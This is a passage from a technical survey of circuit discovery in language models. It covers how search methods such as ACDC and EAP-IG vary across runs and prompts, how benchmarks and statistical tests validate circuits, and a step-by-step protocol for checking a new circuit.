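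Simple addition also conflicts with the removal results. In the five-edge example, the full model scores 3, and removing any one of the three circuits leaves 2, which is still enough for the task. In GPT-2 small, removing one circuit makes the model fail the task, so its circuits must either share necessary edges or interact in ways that a sum can't describe.

### Different edges, same computation

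Bayat Makou and colleagues also found circuits with different edges, but concluded that the circuits carry out one computation. In their copying task, each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, after which the model should repeat the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, based on how common they were in the training data, or from a control mixture that followed their natural frequencies. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

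Circuits for the same band overlapped more than circuits for different bands. The difference was only 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points, but it was statistically reliable in every model. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the average gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the original band. Edges that seemed specific to rare words thus helped almost as much with common ones.

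The set of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The smaller set of edges found in all five recovered 71% in the smallest model and 14% in the largest.

Two further results suggest a common mechanism. Removing any one of the 75 circuits left accuracy below 0.5%, although in the largest model only 21–27% of a band's edges appeared in all three runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts used the same band. The second experiment is particularly useful because it doesn't depend on any discovered circuit.

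### Keeping every edge from a chosen component

The way researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges that the search selected. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a head has edges to 100 later inputs and the search selected one of them, source-level scoring keeps all 100.

For the core shared by all five conditions, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level scoring raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Source-level scoring restores edges that the circuit leaves out, so an incomplete circuit can look nearly perfect. Studies that compare circuits by their attention heads are especially vulnerable to this problem.

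### A control with two real mechanisms

Transfer between conditions is good evidence for a common mechanism only if the same tests can detect separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the ten models, ablating the later attention heads damaged only copying, and ablating the later MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers.

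ACDC circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect mechanisms that are this clearly separate, but mechanisms in a large language model may be more entangled.

The main result is also narrow. There was little reason to expect a different copying mechanism for rare words, and the test could miss an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement found similar transfer, with gains on other bands 94–99% as large as those on the original band.

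### Networks small enough to check every circuit

Nobody can list all the circuits that work in a language model, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed them for a small network in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute exclusive or (XOR). They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy.

They then counted the ways to read each circuit as a sequence of logic gates. Exclusive or, for example, can be described as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". The two descriptions produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps. On average, each circuit had about 536 readings consistent with its neurons' activations, for a total of 45,543.

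The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had only one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model uses its components for many tasks, so it may have fewer explanations than its size alone would suggest.

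The test behind these counts is easy to pass because exclusive or has only four combinations of inputs and a circuit only has to give the right answers. Some of the 85 circuits may also be smaller circuits with unnecessary parts added. Méloux and colleagues note that having several valid explanations may be acceptable if the purpose is to predict or control a network. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know which computation the network performs.

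### Different samples and different wording

Circuits also vary because researchers find them from a limited set of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. An edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt, and the search keeps edges whose average effect is above a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.100, an edge that averages 0.101 in one sample and 0.099 in another will appear only in the first circuit.

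Researchers drew 100 new samples from the original prompts and repeated the circuit search on each, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The circuits it found varied from sample to sample. Exact patching effects in GPT-2 small also varied widely between indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, so better approximations of those effects can't remove all of the variation.

They can remove some of it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to how EAP-IG weights its gradients. Instead of multiplying a unit's total change by the average gradient, their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step:

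$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k),$$

where $a_k$ is the unit's activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient there. Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first step and rises to 1 in the second, while the gradient is 4 in the first and 1 in the second. EAP-IG gives $1\times(4+1)/2=2.5$. CEAP gives $4\times0+1\times1=1$, because the high gradient came when the activation wasn't changing. Circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more.

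Changing the wording had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits formed two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because a task can have any number of templates. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it impossible.

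The evidence does not establish the stronger claim, because Wu and colleagues mainly compared which edges the circuits contain, and the copying experiments show that circuits with different edges can be interchangeable. They do report one failure of transfer, in which patching a circuit meant to promote plural verbs made singular verbs more likely on another prompt. A systematic test across templates would show how common such failures are.

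Some apparent variation between prompts comes from the scoring formula. Wu and colleagues divide the circuit's effect by the full model's effect and measure how far the result is from 1. If the model's effect on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the error is 20, although the two effects differ by only 0.2. Very large errors on single prompts usually came from dividing by a small effect in this way.

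### Many mechanisms or one

These results allow two readings. A model may have several mechanisms for the same behaviour, or it may have one mechanism with spare connections, from which many smaller subgraphs are adequate. The two readings predict different results:

| Experiment | Several mechanisms | One mechanism, many adequate subgraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one circuit from the model | The others still do the task | The task fails |
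| Test a circuit on another kind of prompt | It may fail | It works about as well |
| Add its distinctive edges to the shared core | They help mainly on its own prompts | They help on all prompts |
| Swap internal states between kinds of prompt | The computation breaks | The output follows the swapped state |

The copying results fit the last column in every row. On IOI, the model fails the task after either removal, and a small core does most of the task alone. Both results also fit that column. The differences between templates are the best evidence for several mechanisms. The mechanism more plausibly varies with the template than with word frequency, because the wording can change which steps the model needs.

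The first row can mislead when two mechanisms share a bottleneck, such as the first MLP block, because removing either circuit then disables both. A better experiment would remove only the 1,062 edges of circuit A that B doesn't contain, leaving B intact. If the model could still perform the task, and could also perform it when only B's distinctive edges were removed, neither set of distinctive edges would be necessary. To show that the two sets form alternative routes, a researcher would also have to remove both, keep the 96 shared edges, and find that the model fails the task.

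Bayat Makou and colleagues have direct evidence that searches are noisy and that several subgraphs are adequate. They acknowledge that these results don't rule out independent parallel pathways, and say that only targeted ablation of multiple circuits could show whether the model has them. OR gates make it harder to tell one mechanism from several, because a single mechanism can contain alternative branches at one step and none at the next.

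### What combined circuits estimate

Researchers who run a search several times can combine the results by taking the union, the intersection or a majority vote. The union includes every component found in at least one run, the intersection includes only those found in every run, and a majority vote includes those found in more than half of the runs.

The union contains every edge that at least one run kept, so it estimates which edges can take part in some working circuit. Of the three, it is the most likely to include alternative branches, which the knockout definition requires. But it also accumulates useless edges that runs keep by mistake. If each run has a 2% chance of keeping a particular useless edge, that edge has a 33% chance of entering the union of 20 runs. The last run still added 141 new edges to Chen and colleagues' union.

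The intersection estimates which edges every working circuit needs. It excludes both branches of an OR gate if different runs find different branches, so it can be too small to do the task. Noise can also remove necessary edges. An edge that each run finds 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of appearing in all 20 runs.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select. This majority vote estimates the typical result of the search and removes many accidental choices, but it works less well for redundant parts. If every run keeps one of two equivalent branches, a vote over an odd number of runs keeps exactly one. If there are three equivalent branches and each is equally likely to be kept, a vote over many runs will probably keep none, even though every individual circuit had one.

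The share of runs that select each edge is more informative than any of these sets, but an edge selected in half the runs could be either part of an alternative branch or an unreliable choice. Comparing which edges appear together can help, because two alternative branches should tend to replace each other across runs. If one edge appears mostly when another is absent, a researcher can ablate both together and check whether the behaviour depends on having at least one.

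## How a discovered circuit is validated

Every run of a search can include the same irrelevant edge or miss the same important one, so researchers also check circuits in other ways. They compare the circuits with known answers, test them statistically, test the explanations attached to them and, in small networks, prove that they are faithful. Each of these checks can overlook a missing part, though not always the same one.

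### Agreement with a hand-found circuit

Conmy and colleagues scored their search methods by comparing the edges each method kept with those in the circuit that people had found by hand. The true positive rate is the share of hand-found edges that a method keeps, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. ACDC keeps more edges as its threshold falls, so plotting one rate against the other across thresholds gives a curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is roughly the chance that a random hand-found edge ranks above a random other edge. ACDC had the highest AUC on IOI and Greater-Than, but the scores depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and metric.

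A low false positive rate can still mean many extra edges. In this form, the IOI circuit has nearly 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, so a 1% false positive rate would add about 315 edges that aren't in it.

Comparing a discovered circuit with one found by hand can't reveal a missing part if the hand-found circuit lacks it too. If a search does find that part, the comparison counts it as a false positive, so the search scores lower than an otherwise identical one that misses it.

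A discovered circuit can also contain most of a hand-found circuit's components but miss many of its connections. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the path-scoring method from the MIB leaderboard. The method recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit but only 47.6% of its edges, which the researchers attribute to the much larger number of possible edges. Yet a version of the method scored near the top of the leaderboard for IOI in GPT-2 small. Either many of the hand-found edges are unnecessary, or a circuit can score well on MIB without them because other edges take their place.

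### Transformers with a built-in circuit

A more reliable reference is a model whose circuit researchers built in. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a program written in RASP into the weights of a transformer that runs it. RASP is a small language whose operations match what a transformer can compute. Conmy and colleagues used two Tracr models, the tiny one that outputs the share of characters that are "x" and one that reverses a sequence. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any positive threshold when the replacement values were zeros. It did poorly when they came from other prompts, in the first model because the reference circuit assumed a different replacement value.

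Compiled models are unusually easy to search. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in these models are zero and that no two features share the same space. They therefore trained a more realistic set of 86 transformers, 85 with circuits from Tracr programs and one with a simplified IOI circuit.

Interchange intervention training assigns each step of a program to a component of a transformer. During training, it replaces a component's value with the value that component takes on another input, makes the corresponding replacement at the matching step of the program, and penalises any difference between the two outputs.

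This training does not stop components outside the circuit from affecting the answer. For example, a program might compute $3x+2$ while the transformer computes $a+b-c$, where $a=3x+2$ is in the circuit and $b=c=x$ are outside it. Replacing $a$ with its value for an input of 5 gives 17 in both the program and the transformer, so the training loss is zero. But replacing $b$ alone changes the transformer's output. Gupta and colleagues' stricter version also replaces components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output, which rules out this case.

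Each of the 16 main models was trained until it passed both kinds of replacement on all validation inputs. After training, replacing components outside the circuit with their means had no effect, but replacing them with zeros did. The strict loss allows these components to contribute a constant, so even a built-in circuit is complete only for some replacement values.

On these 16 models, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing ($p\approx0.0004$), and its results were statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG's. Plain EAP did badly, perhaps partly because the models were trained to perfection, which left very small gradients.

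InterpBench can show that a search misses parts of a circuit, since each model's full circuit is known. But its training removes backup components, which are the hardest parts to find. The training replaces a main component's value and requires the output to follow the new value, so a backup that restored the old answer would increase the loss. The models are also tiny, and each does only one task. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a method that fails on InterpBench won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art models. Success on InterpBench is weaker evidence that a method will work on those models, especially for finding redundant parts.

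### MIB and what its scores reward

MIB combines a built-in circuit with ordinary language models. Mueller and colleagues trained one small IOI model in the same way as InterpBench and measured the AUC over its edges. For GPT-2 small and the larger models, where nobody knows the full answer, they used CPR and CMD, on private test prompts that include names and objects absent from the public data. The two approaches rank the methods differently:

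| Method | AUC, built-in IOI circuit (higher is better) | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| True patching effect of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, values from other prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, means | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Li and Janson's mask training | 0.74 | 0.03 |

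Measuring every edge's true effect gave the best CMD on GPT-2 small, but in the model with the built-in circuit, it ranked a true edge above an irrelevant one in only 28% of pairs. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of ablating several together. The exact order of the methods matters little because this is one small model, but the table shows that a method with a good CMD doesn't necessarily find the right edges. Arad and colleagues list no score on the built-in circuit for any of the 2025 entries, including the ones with the best CMD and CPR.

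Mueller and colleagues intended CMD to favour methods that find every strong effect, including negative ones. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that it can penalise them instead, because a method that correctly identifies a strong negative component adds it to the circuit early, which lowers the circuit's score.

Suppose five parts of a model each add 1 to the logit difference and a sixth subtracts 2, so the full model scores 3. A method that ranks the parts by absolute size adds the negative part first. As the circuit grows from one part to six, its faithfulness is −0.67, −0.33, 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, an average distance of 0.83 from the ideal value of 1. If the method adds the negative part last, the values are 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1.33, 1.67 and 1, and the average distance is 0.33. Three of the positive parts give the same score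 as the full model, even though half the parts, including the largest, are missing.

### Statistical tests of a single circuit

Unlike benchmarks, which evaluate search methods, the tests by Shi and colleagues evaluate individual circuits. They applied these tests to six published circuits: two compiled by Tracr, two from small transformers (one for continuing repeated text and one for Docstring), and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small. Each strict test has a null hypothesis that would be true of an ideal circuit and checks whether the data contradict it.

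| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40–60% of prompts | Both Tracr circuits |
| Independence | After removal of the circuit, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Both Tracr circuits, repeated text |
| Minimality | Dropping any edge matters more than dropping at least 90% of useless edges | Both Tracr circuits, repeated text, perhaps Docstring |

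It is unclear whether the Docstring circuit is minimal. The paper's main results count it as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges matter significantly more than useless ones. In the Greater-Than circuit, about half the edges could be removed without any loss of faithfulness.

The equivalence test measures how often a circuit outscores the full model, but not by how much. The IOI circuit outscored GPT-2 small on 24% of prompts, and the other three circuits from trained models outscored theirs on 3% to 10%. Such a consistent shortfall suggests that these circuits lack something helpful, although the replacement values may also disturb the parts that remain. Passing the test is less informative than failing it. A circuit that is 5 logits too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest would pass, while one that is always 0.001 too low would fail.

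The independence test can detect a missing part if that part still carries information about the answer after the circuit is removed. Like the removal test, it can't detect a duplicate that depends on something inside the circuit, such as $b$ in the earlier model $s\times\min(1,a+b)$.

Passing either test means only that the test did not reject the null hypothesis, which is more likely with few prompts or noisy scores. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

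They also ran two less strict tests against random circuits. The first checked whether the circuit is more faithful than random circuits, built by adding random paths from input to output until they reached a chosen size. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits with up to 90% of the model's edges, while the Docstring and repeated-text circuits beat those with up to 30%. Even an incomplete circuit can therefore easily beat random circuits of the same size.

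Random circuits are more useful for finding alternatives to the proposed circuit. If the proposed circuit were the only way to do the task, a random circuit should match its performance only when it contains the whole proposed circuit. Shi and colleagues compared the probability that a random circuit matches the proposed circuit with the probability that it contains it. The repeated-text circuit came closer to meeting this condition than the Docstring circuit did. Some random circuits thus appear to match the Docstring circuit without containing all of it, which is a reason to look for other paths.

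The second test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random set of edges of the same size. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. But when the removed values were replaced with values from other prompts, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. Replacing every value makes the model answer the other prompt, while replacing only the circuit's values gives the rest of the model a mixture of signals from both prompts, which can push the score further off. The size of the damage is therefore a poor measure of how much of the mechanism a circuit contains.

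### Testing the explanation by swapping values

All the tests so far take a circuit as a list of parts. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a claim about what those parts compute. It works backwards from the output:

1. The researcher states what each part computes and which of its inputs matter.
2. The test replaces each part's value with its value from another prompt on which, according to the explanation, it should be the same.
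3. Anything that the explanation calls irrelevant takes its value from a random prompt.
4. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

If the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit passed on only the position of the first "John", their output could be swapped for their output on any sentence where the repeated name is in the same position, whatever the names are. Wang and colleagues found that these heads also carry some information about the name itself, so the swap would insert a signal about the wrong name and probably lower the score. Causal scrubbing can thus reveal that a hypothesis omits a signal carried by a head already in the circuit, which a list of heads can't show.

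It can also reveal missing parts elsewhere, depending on how they combine. If the model answers according to the sign of $a+b$, with both units at 1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John", an explanation that includes only $a$ will fail, because a random value of $b$ often conflicts with it. But if the output is $\min(1,a+b)$ and $a$ is 1, any value of $b$ from 0 to 1 gives the right answer, so the explanation passes without $b$. The test detects two omitted parts that cancel, like $p$ and $q$, only if it takes their values from different prompts. A unit that is constant across the prompts goes undetected, as it does under ordinary resampling.

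MIB's second track uses a simpler test of this kind. Mueller and colleagues state an algorithm, assign each of its variables to a direction or set of features in the model, and swap one variable at a time. For addition, they hypothesize that the model carries the one. Because 17 + 25 requires a carry and 30 + 47 does not, inserting the carry signal from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

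With trained directions for the carry, Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answer in 65% of swaps in its best layer, and Gemma-2 2B in only 35%. The scores for the position of the right answer in multiple-choice science questions were 84% and 88%. A low score for the carry could mean that the models add numbers in some other way, or that a second copy of the signal survives the swap. The test doesn't distinguish the two, but a researcher could then search for the copy. A high score shows that the features encode the variable, but not that the rest of the explanation is complete, because everything else in the model keeps its normal value.

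### Proving that a circuit is faithful

Testing on more prompts can't rule out a failure on the next one. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit matches the model over a continuous region. Let $f_G(z)$ be the full model's output on input $z$, and $f_C(z\mid\alpha)$ the circuit's output when the parts outside it take the values $\alpha$. In its strongest form, the requirement is

$$\big|f_C(z\mid\alpha)-f_G(z)\big|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z\in\mathcal Z \text{ and } \alpha\in\mathcal A .$$

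$\mathcal Z$ contains all small changes to a few chosen inputs, $\mathcal A$ contains all the values that the parts outside the circuit can take for inputs in a region, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. For image classifiers, the output is the logit of the correct class.

To check this, the method joins the full model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that outputs both results. A verification program then calculates bounds on how far the results can differ. If the upper bound is below $\delta$, the results differ by less than $\delta$ everywhere in the region. The search is greedy, like ACDC. It goes through the parts from output to input and drops one only if the verifier can prove that the rest still meets the requirement.

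The proof method was tested on four small vision networks, removing neurons in the first and image filters in the other three. In the first network, which reads handwritten digits, circuits chosen by testing sample images averaged 12.6 of 31 neurons. Only 19% of them stayed within the tolerance when the images could change slightly. The certified circuits averaged 15.8 neurons, and all of them stayed within it. The proof therefore caught omissions that sampling missed, namely neurons that the model needs on almost identical images. Certification took about 10 minutes per circuit, compared with a third of a second for sampling.

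Hadad and colleagues also prove that a greedy search gives a subset-minimal circuit, in which no group of parts is unnecessary, if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness lacks this property, called monotonicity, because adding a negative name mover can push a circuit's score away from the model's. Their requirement is monotonic if $\mathcal A$ covers the input region and includes every mixture of values from different inputs.

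One can find the smallest circuit by looking for blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal from the full model breaks the behaviour. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. In the model $s\times\min(1,a+b)$, the minimal blocking sets are $\{s\}$ and $\{a,b\}$. The smallest circuits that include a part from each are $\{s,a\}$ and $\{s,b\}$.

These circuits are incomplete, but the blocking sets contain the missing information. The pair $\{a,b\}$ blocks the behaviour although neither unit does so alone, so each must be able to replace the other. Listing all small blocking sets would reveal parallel paths and backups. Hadad and colleagues checked sets of up to three parts in the digit network. In GPT-2 small, a researcher could test all pairs and triples of heads by ordinary ablation, but this would not provide a proof.

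The method is still far from working on language models. The largest network it handled had 72 filters, and a certified circuit covers only the neighbourhoods of up to three images rather than a whole task. Sentences also have no obvious neighbourhood, because words don't vary continuously. The certificate covers faithfulness, so it is valid for $\{s,a\}$, and minimizing the circuit removes $b$.

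### Matched controls

For larger models, the usual evidence for a circuit is that removing it damages the behaviour. This evidence is weak without a control, because removing any 20 heads may do some damage. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) proposes a standard comparison in which the researcher removes the proposed group of heads and, separately, five random groups of the same size. For every example, the researcher records the loss, whether the top answer is right, and the logit of the right token. The proposed group passes if removing it worsens all three measures and the effect is clearly distinguishable from that of removing the random groups.

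Xu applied this test to groups of heads that tended to focus their attention on the same prompts. The groups passed in two dense models with about a billion parameters each. A third model, OLMoE, sends each token through a few of many small MLP blocks. Clustering found a statistically real group there too, but removing it improved the loss, so heads that are active together don't necessarily work together on the task.

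Five random groups are too few for a precise comparison. Even if none of them does as much damage as the circuit, the one-sided $p$-value is $1/6$, or 0.17. Five results also give an unreliable estimate of the spread. In one test, Xu found an effect of 36 standard deviations on the loss and attributed its size to five controls whose results happened to be almost identical.

The model must also be able to do the task. Xu calls a group of five heads in OLMo 1B the cleanest case in the study, but the intact model got only 1% of those prompts right. Its loss of 9.47 means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 13,000. Removing the heads raised the loss further, but a model that almost never completes the pattern is a poor choice for finding the circuit that does.

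Matched controls can show that a group matters more than other groups, but not that it is complete. Xu comes closest to detecting an omission in Pythia 1B on ordinary text, where removing the group lowered the right token's logit by 52 standard deviations relative to the controls but raised the loss by only 2 standard deviations. Xu takes this as a sign that later parts of the model make up for some of the damage. That would be a good reason to search for backups, but the gap could also arise if the five controls varied by different amounts on the two measures.

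### Ablating something other than the head

A control doesn't help if the code ablates the wrong thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports such an error in an existing program. In GPT-2 small, each attention block joins the 64-number outputs of its 12 heads end to end and multiplies the resulting 768 numbers by one output matrix.

Ablating a head requires zeroing its 64 numbers before this multiplication. The faulty program zeroed 64 numbers afterwards, when each number can contain contributions from all 12 heads. It therefore removed part of the whole layer's output and left most of the intended head's contribution in place.

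Huang compared the two methods on a task in which the model sees four random words, then the first three again, and should supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the two methods' effects were almost unrelated (correlation 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The result was the same in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model. It is unclear how many published results contain this error, but it is easy to make because the code runs normally and produces plausible effects.

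Using the correct method, Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, which divides its probability by about 1.5. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads, and none of 1,000 sets matched by layer, had as large an average effect. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because GPT-2 small got 99.5% of these prompts right, so ablating a head could reduce the model's confidence without changing many answers. On an arithmetic task, the model got 0% right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy.

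The five heads were not clearly specific to copying. They affected copying more than arithmetic, and this gap was larger than for random heads, but with a $p$-value of only 0.08, which rose to 0.27 with more prompts.

The list also looks incomplete. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers and the fifth is in the last. None is among the four induction heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, although continuing a repeated sequence is what induction heads do. The induction heads may have scored low because the others can compensate when one is ablated. Huang ablated heads only one at a time, and averaged single-head effects even for the control sets, so the experiment couldn't detect such compensation. A list of heads can therefore pass every control and still omit those most directly responsible for the behaviour.

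### A protocol for a new circuit

Suppose a search returns 20 heads for a new task similar to IOI, such as completing "Anna owes Ben money, so Ben sent a reminder to" with "Anna". The full model's average logit difference is 4.0. The scores below are invented to show how to read each test.

1. Test the ablation code. Zero one head and check that only its own numbers change at the input to the output matrix, then undo the ablation and check that the original output returns exactly. If either check fails, the code has a bug and no later result counts.

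2. Check that the model can do the task with names and wordings that the search didn't use. If its accuracy is near zero, there is no ability to explain. If it is near 100%, accuracy will hide damage, so use the logit difference and the log-probability of the right name.

3. Run the same search with the same settings on InterpBench. If it misses known edges there, it will probably miss parts in a larger model too, so change the method before interpreting its circuit.

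4. Measure faithfulness on new prompts, one prompt at a time, with at least two replacement values. If the circuit scores 3.8 with values from matched prompts but 1.5 with means over ordinary text, it probably lacks parts that are constant across the task, such as the signal that a name is due. The second replacement may also be disrupting the model, so inspect the parts that a search keeps only with that value. A score of 5.0 would suggest that the circuit lacks heads that oppose the right answer. A low score with every replacement value means that something central is missing.

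5. Remove the 20 heads from the full model and compare the result with 1,000 random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer. If the random sets do as much damage, the circuit is nothing special. If the circuit's removal leaves a score of 1.8 and random removals leave 3.6, the heads matter, but nearly half of the behaviour survives through a parallel path or a backup. Make the same removal on an unrelated task. If that task suffers equally, the circuit contains general-purpose parts, and the damage says little about this behaviour.

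6. Ablate the same heads in the circuit and in the full model: each head alone, all 190 pairs, each role, and sets chosen to make the gap large. If the model still scores 3.0 without the heads that write the name, while the circuit falls to 0.5, the circuit lacks their replacements. Look for these with conditional co-ablation, or by searching again with only the last-stage heads removed. Add what turns up and return to step 4.

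7. Repeat the search on new samples of prompts and on each wording separately, then test each circuit on the other wordings. If the circuits differ but work equally well everywhere, the differences probably come from the search. If a circuit fails on another wording, the model may use a different mechanism there, or the circuit may lack a step that only this wording requires.

8. Write down what each group of heads computes and swap values that should be interchangeable. If the score falls, the explanation is wrong or leaves out a signal, even if the list of heads is right.

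9. Look for unnecessary heads last, and test each one with various other heads absent. A head that never matters in any tested combination can go. Running this step earlier, or with every other head present, would remove the backups that step 6 added.
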